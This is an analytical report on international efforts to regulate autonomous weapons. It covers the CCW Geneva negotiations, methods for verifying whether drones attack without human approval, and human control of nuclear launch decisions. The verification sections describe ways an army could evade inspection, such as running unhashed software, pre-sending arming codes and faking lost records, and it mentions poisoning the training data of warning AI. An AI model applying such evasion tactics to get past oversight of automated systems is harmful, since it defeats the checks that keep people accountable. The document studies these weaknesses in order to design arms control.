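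A test of purpose is useful for chemicals because it separates the chlorine in a waterworks from the chlorine in a bomb. But everything the Geneva text covers is already a weapon, so a test of purpose would mostly sort weapons by the labels their owners gave them, such as "defensive" or "remotely piloted". A test of capability is harder to evade, but it also covers many weapons that nobody wants to ban, which is another reason for having a second tier.

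In den Bosch also explained that "specific group of targets", a phrase the drafters had added to the definition, means targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. If the crew enter only a category, such as "tanks", and the weapon decides which tanks to attack, the weapon is selecting the targets and the definition covers it. A weapon pointed at one column of tanks that the crew have already found seems to fall outside the definition.

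His statement records how the group proceeded and does not have the force of a treaty, but it is precise enough to apply to real types of weapons.

A warship's last defence against missiles is often an automatic gun such as the US Navy's Phalanx, in service since about 1980. Its radar detects an incoming missile, and in automatic mode the gun fires without anyone pulling a trigger, because the crew may have only seconds to respond. Phalanx is therefore an autonomous weapon, even though it is defensive and predates modern AI. It would readily meet the December rules because it fires at a narrow range of targets close to the ship and the crew can switch it off. The ICRC's extra rules would also allow it, since missiles are military by nature.

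A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target, then dives into it. Models that attack only when an operator watching the video chooses the target fall outside the definition. Israel's Harpy falls inside it, because its users choose only the category of target and the munition finds the radar by homing in on its transmissions. Limits on time and area matter far more for these munitions than for weapons on a ship, since people can gather beside a radar while the munition is still circling. The ICRC's rule on targets would allow attacks on military radars but not a munition whose software looked for lorries, because many lorries are civilian. The ICRC would ban a munition that looked for people, while the December text would at most discourage its use, through the advice to attack only "military objects".

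The hardest case is a remotely piloted drone with an autonomous mode. Suppose a pilot normally chooses the targets over a video link, but the drone can search for vehicles and attack them if jamming cuts the link. Under the chair's reading, the drone is an autonomous weapon because it has this mode, even though the manufacturer could truthfully call it a remotely piloted aircraft. It apparently remains one even when the pilot chooses every target. It probably would not be one if the software could only finish an attack on a tank that the pilot had already marked, because a person would then have selected the target.

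It is less clear whether the definition covers a drone if the manufacturer has installed an autonomous mode but locked it, or could add one overnight in an update. In the loosest sense of the word, almost any modern drone is "capable" of autonomous attack. But if the word refers only to what the software now on board can do, a state can move a drone in or out of the definition by changing that software.

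### What the September 2026 report kept and lost

The expert group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, after the chair had stopped the clock so that the session still officially belonged to the 4th. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The definition survived, as did the principle that complying with the law requires human control and judgement. The report also restricts systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Much else had gone, as Human Rights Watch and press reports describe:

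| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Stages covered | Design, development and use | References to design and development removed |
| Body of law | International law, especially humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Removed |
| Technical standards | Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Removed |
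| Targets that AI identifies | A person reviews them before a strike | Removed |

The ICRC had lost one of its main points, a rule on targets that are military by nature, before the final session began. It cited the December clause on "military objects" as an earlier form of this rule, and complained in August that the July draft had dropped the restriction.

The loss of the technical standards probably matters most. The ICRC had argued that they gave practical effect to the prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate. That prohibition was still in the draft on the last evening, but without the standards it has no engineering test. A developer could measure how reliably a system distinguishes a tank from a tractor and fail it below some threshold, but lawyers will have to judge whether a commander could "anticipate" the effects, often only after something has gone wrong.

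Removing design and development from the text has a similar effect. Engineers determine much of an autonomous weapon's behavior by choosing its training data and sensors, long before a commander launches it. The report's draft on the last evening still covered part of this stage, since it provided for legal reviews of new weapons.

The clause on human review of targets is harder to assess. If it required a person to approve every target just before the strike, the weapon would no longer be autonomous under the group's definition, and the clause would have come close to a general ban. If it only required someone to check a list of targets before the mission, it would have been consistent with the rest of the text. Either way, a government that wanted to let weapons find their own targets had reason to object.

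The *Washington Post* reported on 26 September that American and Russian diplomats had pushed for the deletions, citing three people familiar with the talks and documents it had seen. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, summarised its account for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The United States and Russia each had about ten lawyers working on the text in a session closed to UN cameras and civil society observers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, says the revisions came in the last fifteen hours of the talks.

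These press accounts all rest on the *Post*'s reporting, but other evidence supports their main point. Human Rights Watch also names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. Austria told a preparatory meeting the following week that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

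The United States was revising its own rules at the same time. A 2023 Pentagon directive contained several provisions like those dropped in Geneva. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, but the government had not published one by late September. The United States may be about to loosen its rules at home, which would give it a motive to keep such provisions out of an international text, though nobody has shown that this is why they were dropped.

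Some states accepted the report but qualified their acceptance. Türkiye put on record that phrases with "must" only reflected obligations a state already had, that references to human control set no new legal standard, and that nothing in the text required anyone to share source code or training data. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. Russia welcomed the report but wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control.

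Supporters of a treaty accepted what remained of the draft rules. Austria called the result "quite below our expectations" but still a solid basis for negotiation. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules. Of these, 70 were CCW members, more than half the membership.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The members' Seventh Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The main proposal, to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, had a clear majority early in the week. A dozen states wanted to finish within one year. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Brazil, Mexico, Panama, New Zealand, Austria, Belgium and Ireland led the push for a binding protocol. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing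 law was enough. By midweek the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

Under the consensus rule the majority had to find words that Washington and Moscow would accept. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the drafts as they changed:

| Time | Proposed wording of the mandate |
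|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
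| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The idea of a "framework protocol" puzzled delegates, because the CCW is itself a framework to which states add protocols. By two in the morning the majority had given up any promise that the result would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow allowing negotiations of any kind. Løvold's account of the closed meetings relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, so the motives are less certain than the wording.

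A mandate to "negotiate" a protocol would have committed the members to working towards a treaty, whereas "elaborate" lets them spend two years on a text that may never bind anyone. Dropping the words "prohibitions and restrictions" was arguably worse, because the two-tier approach consists of exactly those. The new mandate goes a little further than the one from 2023, under which the experts had to "consider and formulate" a set of elements. Now they have to produce an instrument.

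They will do so in 2027 and 2028, and then recommend whether the members should adopt it as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. That decision will again need consensus. The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided over the conference, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. The obvious place to gather support is the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In 2023 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed the first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, though such resolutions are not binding. Governments have gone outside the CCW before. After its members agreed only to restrict anti-personnel land mines in 1996, Canada and other governments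 negotiated a complete ban elsewhere within about a year. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way could include the ICRC's ban on targeting people, but it would probably not bind the two governments that did most to weaken the text in Geneva.

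## Checking whether a weapon is autonomous

The rules drafted in Geneva leave each state to check its own autonomous weapons. Governments would have difficulty checking each other's, because a change of software alone can make a remotely operated machine autonomous from one day to the next.

A loitering munition with a camera, a radio and a hand-sized computer might have two modes. In confirmation mode, the software searches the video for vehicles and draws a box around each one, and the munition dives only after an operator picks a box. In autonomous mode, the software draws the same boxes, and the munition dives at the vehicle the software rates most likely to be a target. The two modes share nearly all their code and may differ only in whether the program waits for the operator's signal. A technician can change that with an update or a setting.

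Russia's V2U seems to be a weapon of this kind. Ukrainian military intelligence published a description of it in June 2025, which Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) treats with some caution. The drone can reportedly use AI to navigate and strike targets. An operator can also fly it manually through a Ukrainian mobile phone network, according to United24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia’s AI-powered V2U strike drone*.

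The Geneva definition covers a munition that can attack either with or without an operator, whichever mode the crew uses. An inspector might want to know whether the munition can attack without an operator or whether it did so in a particular strike, and these questions need different kinds of evidence.

### What the outside of a weapon shows

Satellite images might show launchers, storage sheds and large exercises, but not which mode a munition is in. Exercises are the most promising evidence of the three. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, argue that a powerful autonomous weapon needs extensive testing while it controls itself, and that a state would struggle to hide this testing. Their argument is plausible for a new kind of swarm, but less so for the munition with two modes, because an ordinary exercise in confirmation mode already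 tests the search, the recognition and the dive.

An inspector standing next to the munition would learn little more. Nuclear inspectors once had a similar problem with two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, but the two looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). Software gives off no comparable signal that experts could measure and agree on.

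Several researchers have therefore looked for physical signs that usually accompany autonomy. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) discusses radio links, chips, reaction speed and the number of drones in an attack. The table shows how each of these signs can mislead when checking compliance with a rule against autonomous attack.

| Sign of autonomy | Permitted weapons it would flag | Autonomous weapons it would miss |
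|---|---|---|
| No radio receiver | A munition that flies to fixed coordinates | Any munition with both modes |
| A chip designed for AI | A drone that uses the chip only to navigate | A small drone with an ordinary processor |
| Very fast reactions | A drone homing in on a target that its operator has marked | A munition programmed to pause before attacking |
| More drones than operators could control | Drones flying preset GPS routes | Drones launched a few at a time |
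| Small size and a warhead | Remotely piloted drones of the same size | Larger autonomous weapons |

A missing radio is the best single clue, because a weapon that cannot receive orders in flight must be acting on its own or following a fixed plan. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* quotes a description of one Russian drone that carried "only a camera and a computer". But finding a radio does not rule out autonomy. Gubrud (2014) points out in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that a weapon with a link to an operator may also be able to work without one.

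Researchers disagree about how much the absence of an AI chip would show. Kallenborn thinks it would be strong evidence that a drone is not autonomous. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, proposes opening a weapon and looking for such chips as a quick first check that would reveal few design secrets, but he warns that an ordinary processor may be enough for a small drone. His warning seems right, especially when the targets are simple. Israel's Harpy was searching for radars long before anyone sold AI chips.

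The number of operators per vehicle is informative only in very large attacks. Suppose that 60 munitions hit 60 vehicles in two minutes, and intelligence indicates that the unit has six operators. Each operator would have had to confirm a target every twelve seconds, which is hasty but possible. With 600 munitions, each operator would have had 1.2 seconds per target, and human control would be hard to believe. Even then, the army could say that more operators were working elsewhere.

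Lamberth and Scharre suggest avoiding the problem by limiting features that outsiders can see, such as size, weight and payload. A government worried about swarms that hunt people could propose banning all small armed drones, however they are controlled. Cold War negotiators similarly banned or limited whole classes of missile, including some that carried no nuclear warhead, because inspectors could not easily check what each one carried.

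A ban of this kind would cover the munition in both modes, and an inspector could enforce it without seeing any code. To cheat, a country would have to hide complete weapons or keep unarmed drones ready to be fitted with explosives. Keeping unarmed drones ready would be easy. Ukrainian forces can already adapt small drones quickly to different missions, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The larger obstacle is that armies would have to give up remotely piloted drones too. Russia and Ukraine have each built more than a million drones, and about 40 countries own armed ones. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, would prefer a complete ban but accepts that it is too late for one.

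### Reading the code

Lamberth and Scharre also consider intrusive inspections, in which outsiders examine the software. An inspector with the munition's full source code and enough time could probably determine whether the program waits for an operator. But even well-documented software is hard to follow, and a government could deliberately make it harder. The trade-off between detecting violations and disclosing secrets is also severe here, because the code would reveal what the munition recognises and how it responds to jamming.

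Mittelsteadt's main proposal is to open only part of the code to inspectors. A drone's software consists of subsystems for navigation, communications, weapons release and so on. The owner would put the subsystem that uses force in a "verification zone", which inspectors could examine. Everything else would stay in closed "quarantine zones", and the inspectors would assume that these contain AI.

The inspectors then trace where the weapons subsystem gets its orders. If an order to fire can come from a closed zone, the drone fails the inspection, because AI might have issued the order. If orders can come only from an open zone that leads back to a person, the drone passes. To make this easier to check, Mittelsteadt would route all commands through a short piece of software called a checkpoint. A mixed version could let a navigation program send the weapon coordinates but not the command to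 fire.

This works best for a large drone that releases missiles. A loitering munition has no separate act of firing because the aircraft is the weapon, so any program that can steer it can aim it at a target. Inspectors would need to see the flight controls as well, or the designers would have to confine the human decision to a smaller component. They could, for example, build a fuze that arms only when it receives a coded message from the operator's console. Inspectors could then examine the fuze without seeing most of the software.

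An army could get around the fuze by sending the message at launch, before the munition had found a target, or by having a program at the ground station send it automatically. A checkpoint can show which channel a command came through, but not whether a person sent it.

Mittelsteadt accepts that many existing weapons are too interconnected to divide in this way and expects the change to come gradually with new designs. Common software standards might help by making subsystems easier to separate, but they could also make subsystems easier to replace after an inspection. According to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026), the US Air Force validated one such standard for autonomous aircraft, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, in February 2026.

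### The problem of updates

Even if inspectors read everything and find no autonomous mode, the army can install one the evening they leave. Mittelsteadt uses a test from the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who thought verification effective if it revealed any militarily significant violation in time to respond. An annual inspection would fail this test if an update could convert a whole stock of munitions in a few days.

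One remedy is to keep a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of the approved code. In Mittelsteadt's example, a hash function turns the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into a string of 64 characters. Inspectors would keep the string for the weapon's software and compute it again on the next visit to check whether the code had changed. They could not reconstruct the code from the string. A device on the weapon might also compute the hash regularly and transmit it to them.

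Forging a matching hash is close to impossible, so an army that wanted to cheat would try to keep the forbidden software out of the measurement. It could keep the approved program in the memory that inspectors check and run another from a second computer. It could also put the forbidden mode in a settings file that the hash did not cover. Honest armies would have trouble too, because every legitimate update changes the hash and would require another inspection. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports that some participants in the 2026 Geneva talks were concerned about the constant updating of AI systems, though they wanted updates to trigger new training and technical support.

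Mittelsteadt also suggests obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still runs but people cannot understand it. Inspectors could keep a scrambled copy and compare it with the version they found later. The US military research agency DARPA estimated that the best methods then available would take about a day to break. Even an unbroken copy would be risky to hand over, because a rival could run it on pictures of disguised tanks and see which ones it missed.

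His most unusual proposal uses the faint electromagnetic radiation that computers emit. A sensor attached to the munition would learn the normal pattern and report any change, without reading the code. In research funded by DARPA, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99 percent of the time. But wear, power lines and jamming equipment also alter the radiation, and removing one instruction to wait might alter it far less than malicious software does. The sensor would also have nothing to measure while the munition is switched off in storage, where it spends most of its life.

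Lamberth and Scharre suggest building the restriction into hardware, such as by storing the relevant code in memory that nobody can rewrite. To remove the restriction, an army would then have to replace a part, which is slower than sending an update but not difficult in a cheap drone. They also warn that continuous monitoring could raise false alarms. If an army installed a harmless improvement just before a war, its rival might conclude that it was breaking the treaty.

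More recent proposals rely on cryptography. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists "zero-knowledge code review" among the possible tools. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In principle, the munition's owner could prove, without revealing the program, that it never makes the munition dive without an operator's signal. Inspectors would still need to know that the munition was running that program. The paper also advises against relying on tests of a model's behaviour, partly because developers could corrupt them.

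An essay in War on the Rocks argues that progress on one of these problems can make another worse. Better analysis of monitoring data, for example, would reveal more violations but also more of a government's secrets.

### What wreckage shows

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Ukrainian officials and specialists concluded that operators had sent the drone to the station and that it had then chosen exactly what to hit, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* investigation. In the wreckage, they found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run AI models. The recognition software was unencrypted and still readable, as Katola reported in *A Russian drone chose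 its own target and killed three* (2026).

Investigators will seldom have better evidence than this, and it still doesn't settle whether the drone was autonomous. Under the chair's reading of the Geneva definition, a government could claim that its operators had selected the petrol station as the target and that the drone had only chosen where to strike it. To check that claim, investigators would need to know what instructions the operators gave, which the recognition software might not show.

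Wreckage from the munition with two modes could prove that the autonomous mode was installed, but it would show which mode was on only if a log survived. Kallenborn notes that investigators may recover flight logs, images and video, but that military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. A loitering munition that explodes as intended also destroys most of the evidence, so investigators would learn mainly from those that crashed or failed to explode.

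The side that holds the wreckage often has a reason to accuse the other, so the findings would be more credible if outsiders took part. Conflict Armament Research, a private firm that traces weapons, has already examined downed Russian drones. An army that expected such examinations would probably encrypt its software, which would cost very little.

### A sealed record of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann avoid having to prove that a program lacks an autonomous mode. They propose a treaty under which a person must select every target and decide on every attack, with narrow exceptions for defences against incoming missiles. Inspectors would then look for proof of the human decision. For the munition with two modes, the scheme would work roughly as follows:

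1. The operator and the responsible commander each have a personal electronic key, and the weapon does not work without them.
2. The console records what the operator sees, the commands the operator gives, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls.
3. When the operator confirms a target, the console computes a hash of the record. A tamper-resistant device stores the hash and the time. The designers call the device a "glass box" because anyone may know how it works.
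4. The console sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the munition, which also notes when the attack takes place.
5. International inspectors periodically collect the hashes and times. The army keeps the records themselves.
6. If a strike looks suspicious, or a random draw selects it, the inspectors ask for the record.

The inspectors already hold a hash of the record. When the army later gives them the record itself, they hash it with the same function and check that the result matches. If anyone has altered the record since the attack, the two hashes will differ. The inspectors also check that the console's time stamp is earlier than the munition's, since an order has to come before the attack it causes.

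Altmann expects the inspectors to wait months, though probably not much more than a year, before seeing the record, so that it is of no use to an enemy in the fighting. Until then, they hold only hashes, which are strings of characters. Gubrud and Altmann write that a stolen database of hashes would reveal no useful intelligence. That is slightly too optimistic if the time stamps are stored with the hashes, because an enemy could count the attacks and see when they happened. The army might worry more about having to register all its remotely operated weapons.

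Loitering munitions are a particular problem because they destroy the second glass box when they hit. In Altmann's revised version, the munition sends its data to the control station just before the attack, and the station computes both hashes. This preserves the evidence, but all of it then comes from equipment held by the army under suspicion.

A hash proves that a record has not changed since the console sealed it, but not that the record was truthful to begin with. An army could tell a soldier to confirm whatever target the munition had chosen, and the video would still show a hand pressing a button at the right moment. Gubrud and Altmann try to prevent this by requiring commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment. The recording could show what was on the screen, but little about how carefully anyone looked at it.

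An army could also keep some munitions off the register and give them no glass boxes. Inspectors would then have to connect a strike with a missing record. Wreckage would help, because a munition fragment with no matching hash would be strong evidence of cheating, even if the munition's software was encrypted.

Jamming may be the most serious problem. Armies want an autonomous mode largely because an enemy can cut the radio link, and without a link the console cannot send anything to the munition. An army would then have to call off the attack, but it could cheat by letting the munition continue and later claiming that shelling had destroyed the console. Treating every missing record as a treaty violation would also punish units that really had lost their equipment. Altmann acknowledges that researchers have not yet studied cheating systematically and that weapons that destroy themselves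 need their own rules.

Sealed records still look like the most practical of these proposals, because armies already routinely record remotely controlled attacks and the extra equipment would be cheap. The records could also help check compliance with the weaker rules discussed in Geneva, which allow autonomous attacks within limits. A log could show how long a munition searched, where it flew and how many targets it engaged. An earlier Geneva draft required the effects of autonomous weapons to be "traceable", which might have supported a duty to keep such logs. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked states in January to restore that wording, but the final report left it out.

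### Türkiye's objection

Türkiye recorded its reservation about sharing source code and training data hours before the Geneva experts adopted their report in September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye also wanted to protect proprietary technologies and legitimate research, development and industrial activities. The December draft had contained no request for code, so Türkiye was apparently guarding against later demands.

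Better records might have settled a dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone. In March 2021, a United Nations report alleged that a Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Türkiye's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone in this way, though he acknowledged that Turkish weapons could have the technology.

The need for secrecy is a strong objection to full code review. It is a weaker objection to Mittelsteadt's zones, which would let inspectors see only part of the program, and it hardly applies to sealed records, because inspectors would receive only hashes and, for a few attacks, video.

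Türkiye also said, more importantly for sealed records, that references to human control should not be read as requiring constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. A government with this view may see no reason to prove that a person approved each attack, because it does not accept that a person must do so. No method of checking will satisfy a government that objects to the rule itself. Altmann notes that governments have sometimes complained that a treaty was unverifiable to avoid arguing against it openly.

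### Treaties with little or no verification

Supporters of a treaty can reply that states have often agreed to ban weapons without inspecting each other. Gubrud and Altmann give the examples of bullets that flatten in the body, weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, and blinding lasers. States regularly respect these bans even though they have no compliance measures. But armies gave up little by accepting them, and they could lose more by giving up an autonomous mode, which could let a munition reach its target despite jamming.

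The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is a harder test because the weapons could be valuable and easy to hide. It has no inspectors. Most members appear to have complied, and Scharre and Lamberth count the ban on biological weapons among the most successful arms control agreements, despite some violators. But the Soviet Union, which had helped draft the convention, secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while a member. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. The software that makes a weapon autonomous is at least as easy to hide as biological weapons, and a leak would not cause an outbreak that could expose a violation.

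The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 has a better record. Its members must report on their stockpiles and have destroyed more than 55 million mines. It has no permanent inspectorate, but a network of campaigners and researchers publishes the Landmine Monitor, which Gubrud and Altmann describe as the treaty's de facto verification system. Members have rarely used mines, although investigators found evidence that Ukraine scattered some around Izium in 2022. The treaty's worst setback came in the winter of 2025–26, when Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland openly withdrew because they feared Russia.

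The Landmine Monitor can document violations partly because mines stay in the ground and injure people for years, leaving evidence that journalists, doctors and clearance teams can find. A loitering munition leaves a crater and some fragments, which may look the same whether or not an operator confirmed the target.

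## Nuclear command: keeping the launch decision with people

Governments have been more willing to reserve the decision to launch nuclear weapons for people than any other military function. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state orders, releases or withholds its nuclear weapons. A rule that a person must decide on a launch restricts a function, as the Geneva draft on autonomous weapons does, so negotiators do not have to define AI.

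Analysts often call human control of nuclear launch decisions the easiest limit on military AI to agree on. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and each has only a few systems for ordering a launch, whereas dozens of armies can buy armed drones. All nine fear an accidental nuclear war. Their leaders also seem to give up little by agreeing, since few want to share the launch decision with a machine.

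Keeping the launch decision with people has some military disadvantage, however. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that faster and stealthier missiles could leave an American president too little time to respond, and that the United States might need an automated system that would retaliate anyway. Few strategists agreed, but any state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack has some reason to want such a system.

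### From sensors to launch

A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine close to the coast could take much less. A government that wants to respond before the missiles land has to go through six steps in that time.

| Step | What happens | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars later track the missiles | Pick faint signals out of the noise |
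| Warning | Crews and software judge whether the signals show an attack | Classify the event and filter out false alarms |
| Assessment | Officers report how many missiles are coming, from where, and how sure they are | Combine sources and predict targets |
| Options | Planners set out possible responses and their effects | Draft and rank strike plans |
| Decision | The leader chooses a response, or none | Recommend a response or, in principle, choose it |
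| Launch | Staff authenticate and send the order, and crews carry it out | Route messages or, in principle, fire |

A rule that covers only the decision and the launch doesn't limit AI in the first four steps, where armed forces are most interested in using it. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network. In the United States, China and Russia, she found interest in using AI for early warning, command decisions and targeting. Russian sources also discuss using it to plan retaliation.

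The United States already uses some AI in the command responsible for its nuclear forces. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said AI and machine learning are "now integral" to its mission, because they help it interpret vast streams of data. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), an Arms Control Association speech given by Daryl Kimball that July, quotes him. The command also has conventional duties, and in the quoted remark he does not identify any nuclear task that depends on AI.

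ORF points out that using AI in the early steps could help prevent an accidental nuclear launch, because more accurate processing could reduce false alarms. But developers have very little real data to train or test such a system with, since no country has ever detected a large nuclear attack. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a Singapore research school, warn in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026) that a model that does well in simulations may fail in real operations. An enemy might also corrupt the training data so that the model ignores a particular threat, and this might not be discovered until a crisis.

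Mistakes in the early steps matter because the leader never sees the raw data. A president hears that a certain number of missiles are on their way and chooses from a short list of responses. If software produced both the number and the list, it has already shaped most of the decision.

The best-known false alarm happened at the warning step. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

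Petrov had no authority to launch anything. If the Soviet Union had promised only to keep the launch decision with people, it could have replaced him with software without breaking the promise, and its leaders might then have had to decide on the basis of a report that five missiles were coming. Even so, officers above Petrov could also have doubted the report, and a well-designed program might have dismissed a report of only five missiles, though someone would have had to think of that case in advance.

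### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, leads people to miss problems because the machine did not report them, or to follow the machine's advice when other evidence shows that the advice is wrong.

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight and gave some of the students a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students who had it missed the problem far more often than students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, most followed it, even though they knew the gauges were accurate.

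Students in a simulator have less training than missile officers and much less at stake, but trained crews make similar mistakes. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the soldiers, who had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and decided to fire.

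Experience with AI may reduce automation bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to defer to it too much, and those who knew the most were less likely to. This suggests training could help, though it can't give officers experience of a real nuclear attack.

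Nuclear warning is an especially bad setting for automation bias because real attacks are so rare. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on a given night is one in a million, and that a warning system always detects an attack but also raises a false alarm on one night in ten thousand. Over a million nights it would raise about a hundred false alarms and one true one, so the chance that any given alarm is real is only about 1 percent. The officer on duty, who has seen the system work properly for years, will probably feel much surer than that. (In a crisis an attack is likelier, so an alarm then deserves more belief, but a mistake is also more dangerous.)

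Kimball's speech adds that the speed AI makes possible may weaken human oversight of both the main decisions and the plans behind them. A leader who has one minute instead of six probably can't ask why the system is warning of an attack, but the government could still truthfully state that a person decided.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

As far as is known, the Soviet Union came closer than any other state to automating the launch itself. Its Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, was meant to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers and designers, so the details are uncertain.

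In their accounts, the leaders would switch Perimeter on during a crisis. It would then check for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and for contact with the military leadership. If it detected explosions and had lost contact, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners also considered a version without the officers, known as the Dead Hand, but reportedly rejected it.

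The Soviet Perimeter system needed no AI in the modern sense, so a ban on AI in nuclear command would not have covered even the fully automatic version. A requirement that people make the launch decision would have prohibited that version and allowed the one in which officers decided. Yet those officers would have had little information beyond sensor readings and the loss of contact with their leaders.

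A system of this kind may also have made accidental war less likely in one respect. Leaders who are sure their forces will retaliate even after their own deaths have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning and can wait to see whether the missiles are real.

### What governments have promised

Since 2022 several nuclear states have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, though their promises cover different parts of the command chain. The United States, Britain and France made a joint commitment in a paper for the 2022 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States repeated much of it in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the official account of its nuclear policy. Britain also promised "human political control" of its nuclear weapons in a separate 2022 policy on military AI.

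| Commitment | Who made it | What it covers | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint paper, July 2022 | United States, Britain, France | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Written, not legally binding |
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | United States | A human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to start or end nuclear use | Written national policy, which a later president can replace |
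| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | United States, China | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Written in each government's account of the meeting, not binding |
| Defence authorisation act, December 2024 | US Congress | "Positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Written in a statute, as a statement of policy |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | UN General Assembly | "Command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons" | Written, not binding |
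| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | United States, China | "Any military decisions", or a "major military operation" | Announced orally by the US treasury secretary |

The 2022 joint paper promised more than any other commitment by a nuclear state. It promised "human control and involvement" in actions "critical" to "informing" and "executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" a decision includes warning and assessment, so replacing an officer in Petrov's role with software would probably break the promise. "Executing" a decision includes transmitting the order and launching the weapons. But each government judges for itself which actions are "critical", and a single officer glancing at a screen might satisfy the requirement for "human control and involvement".

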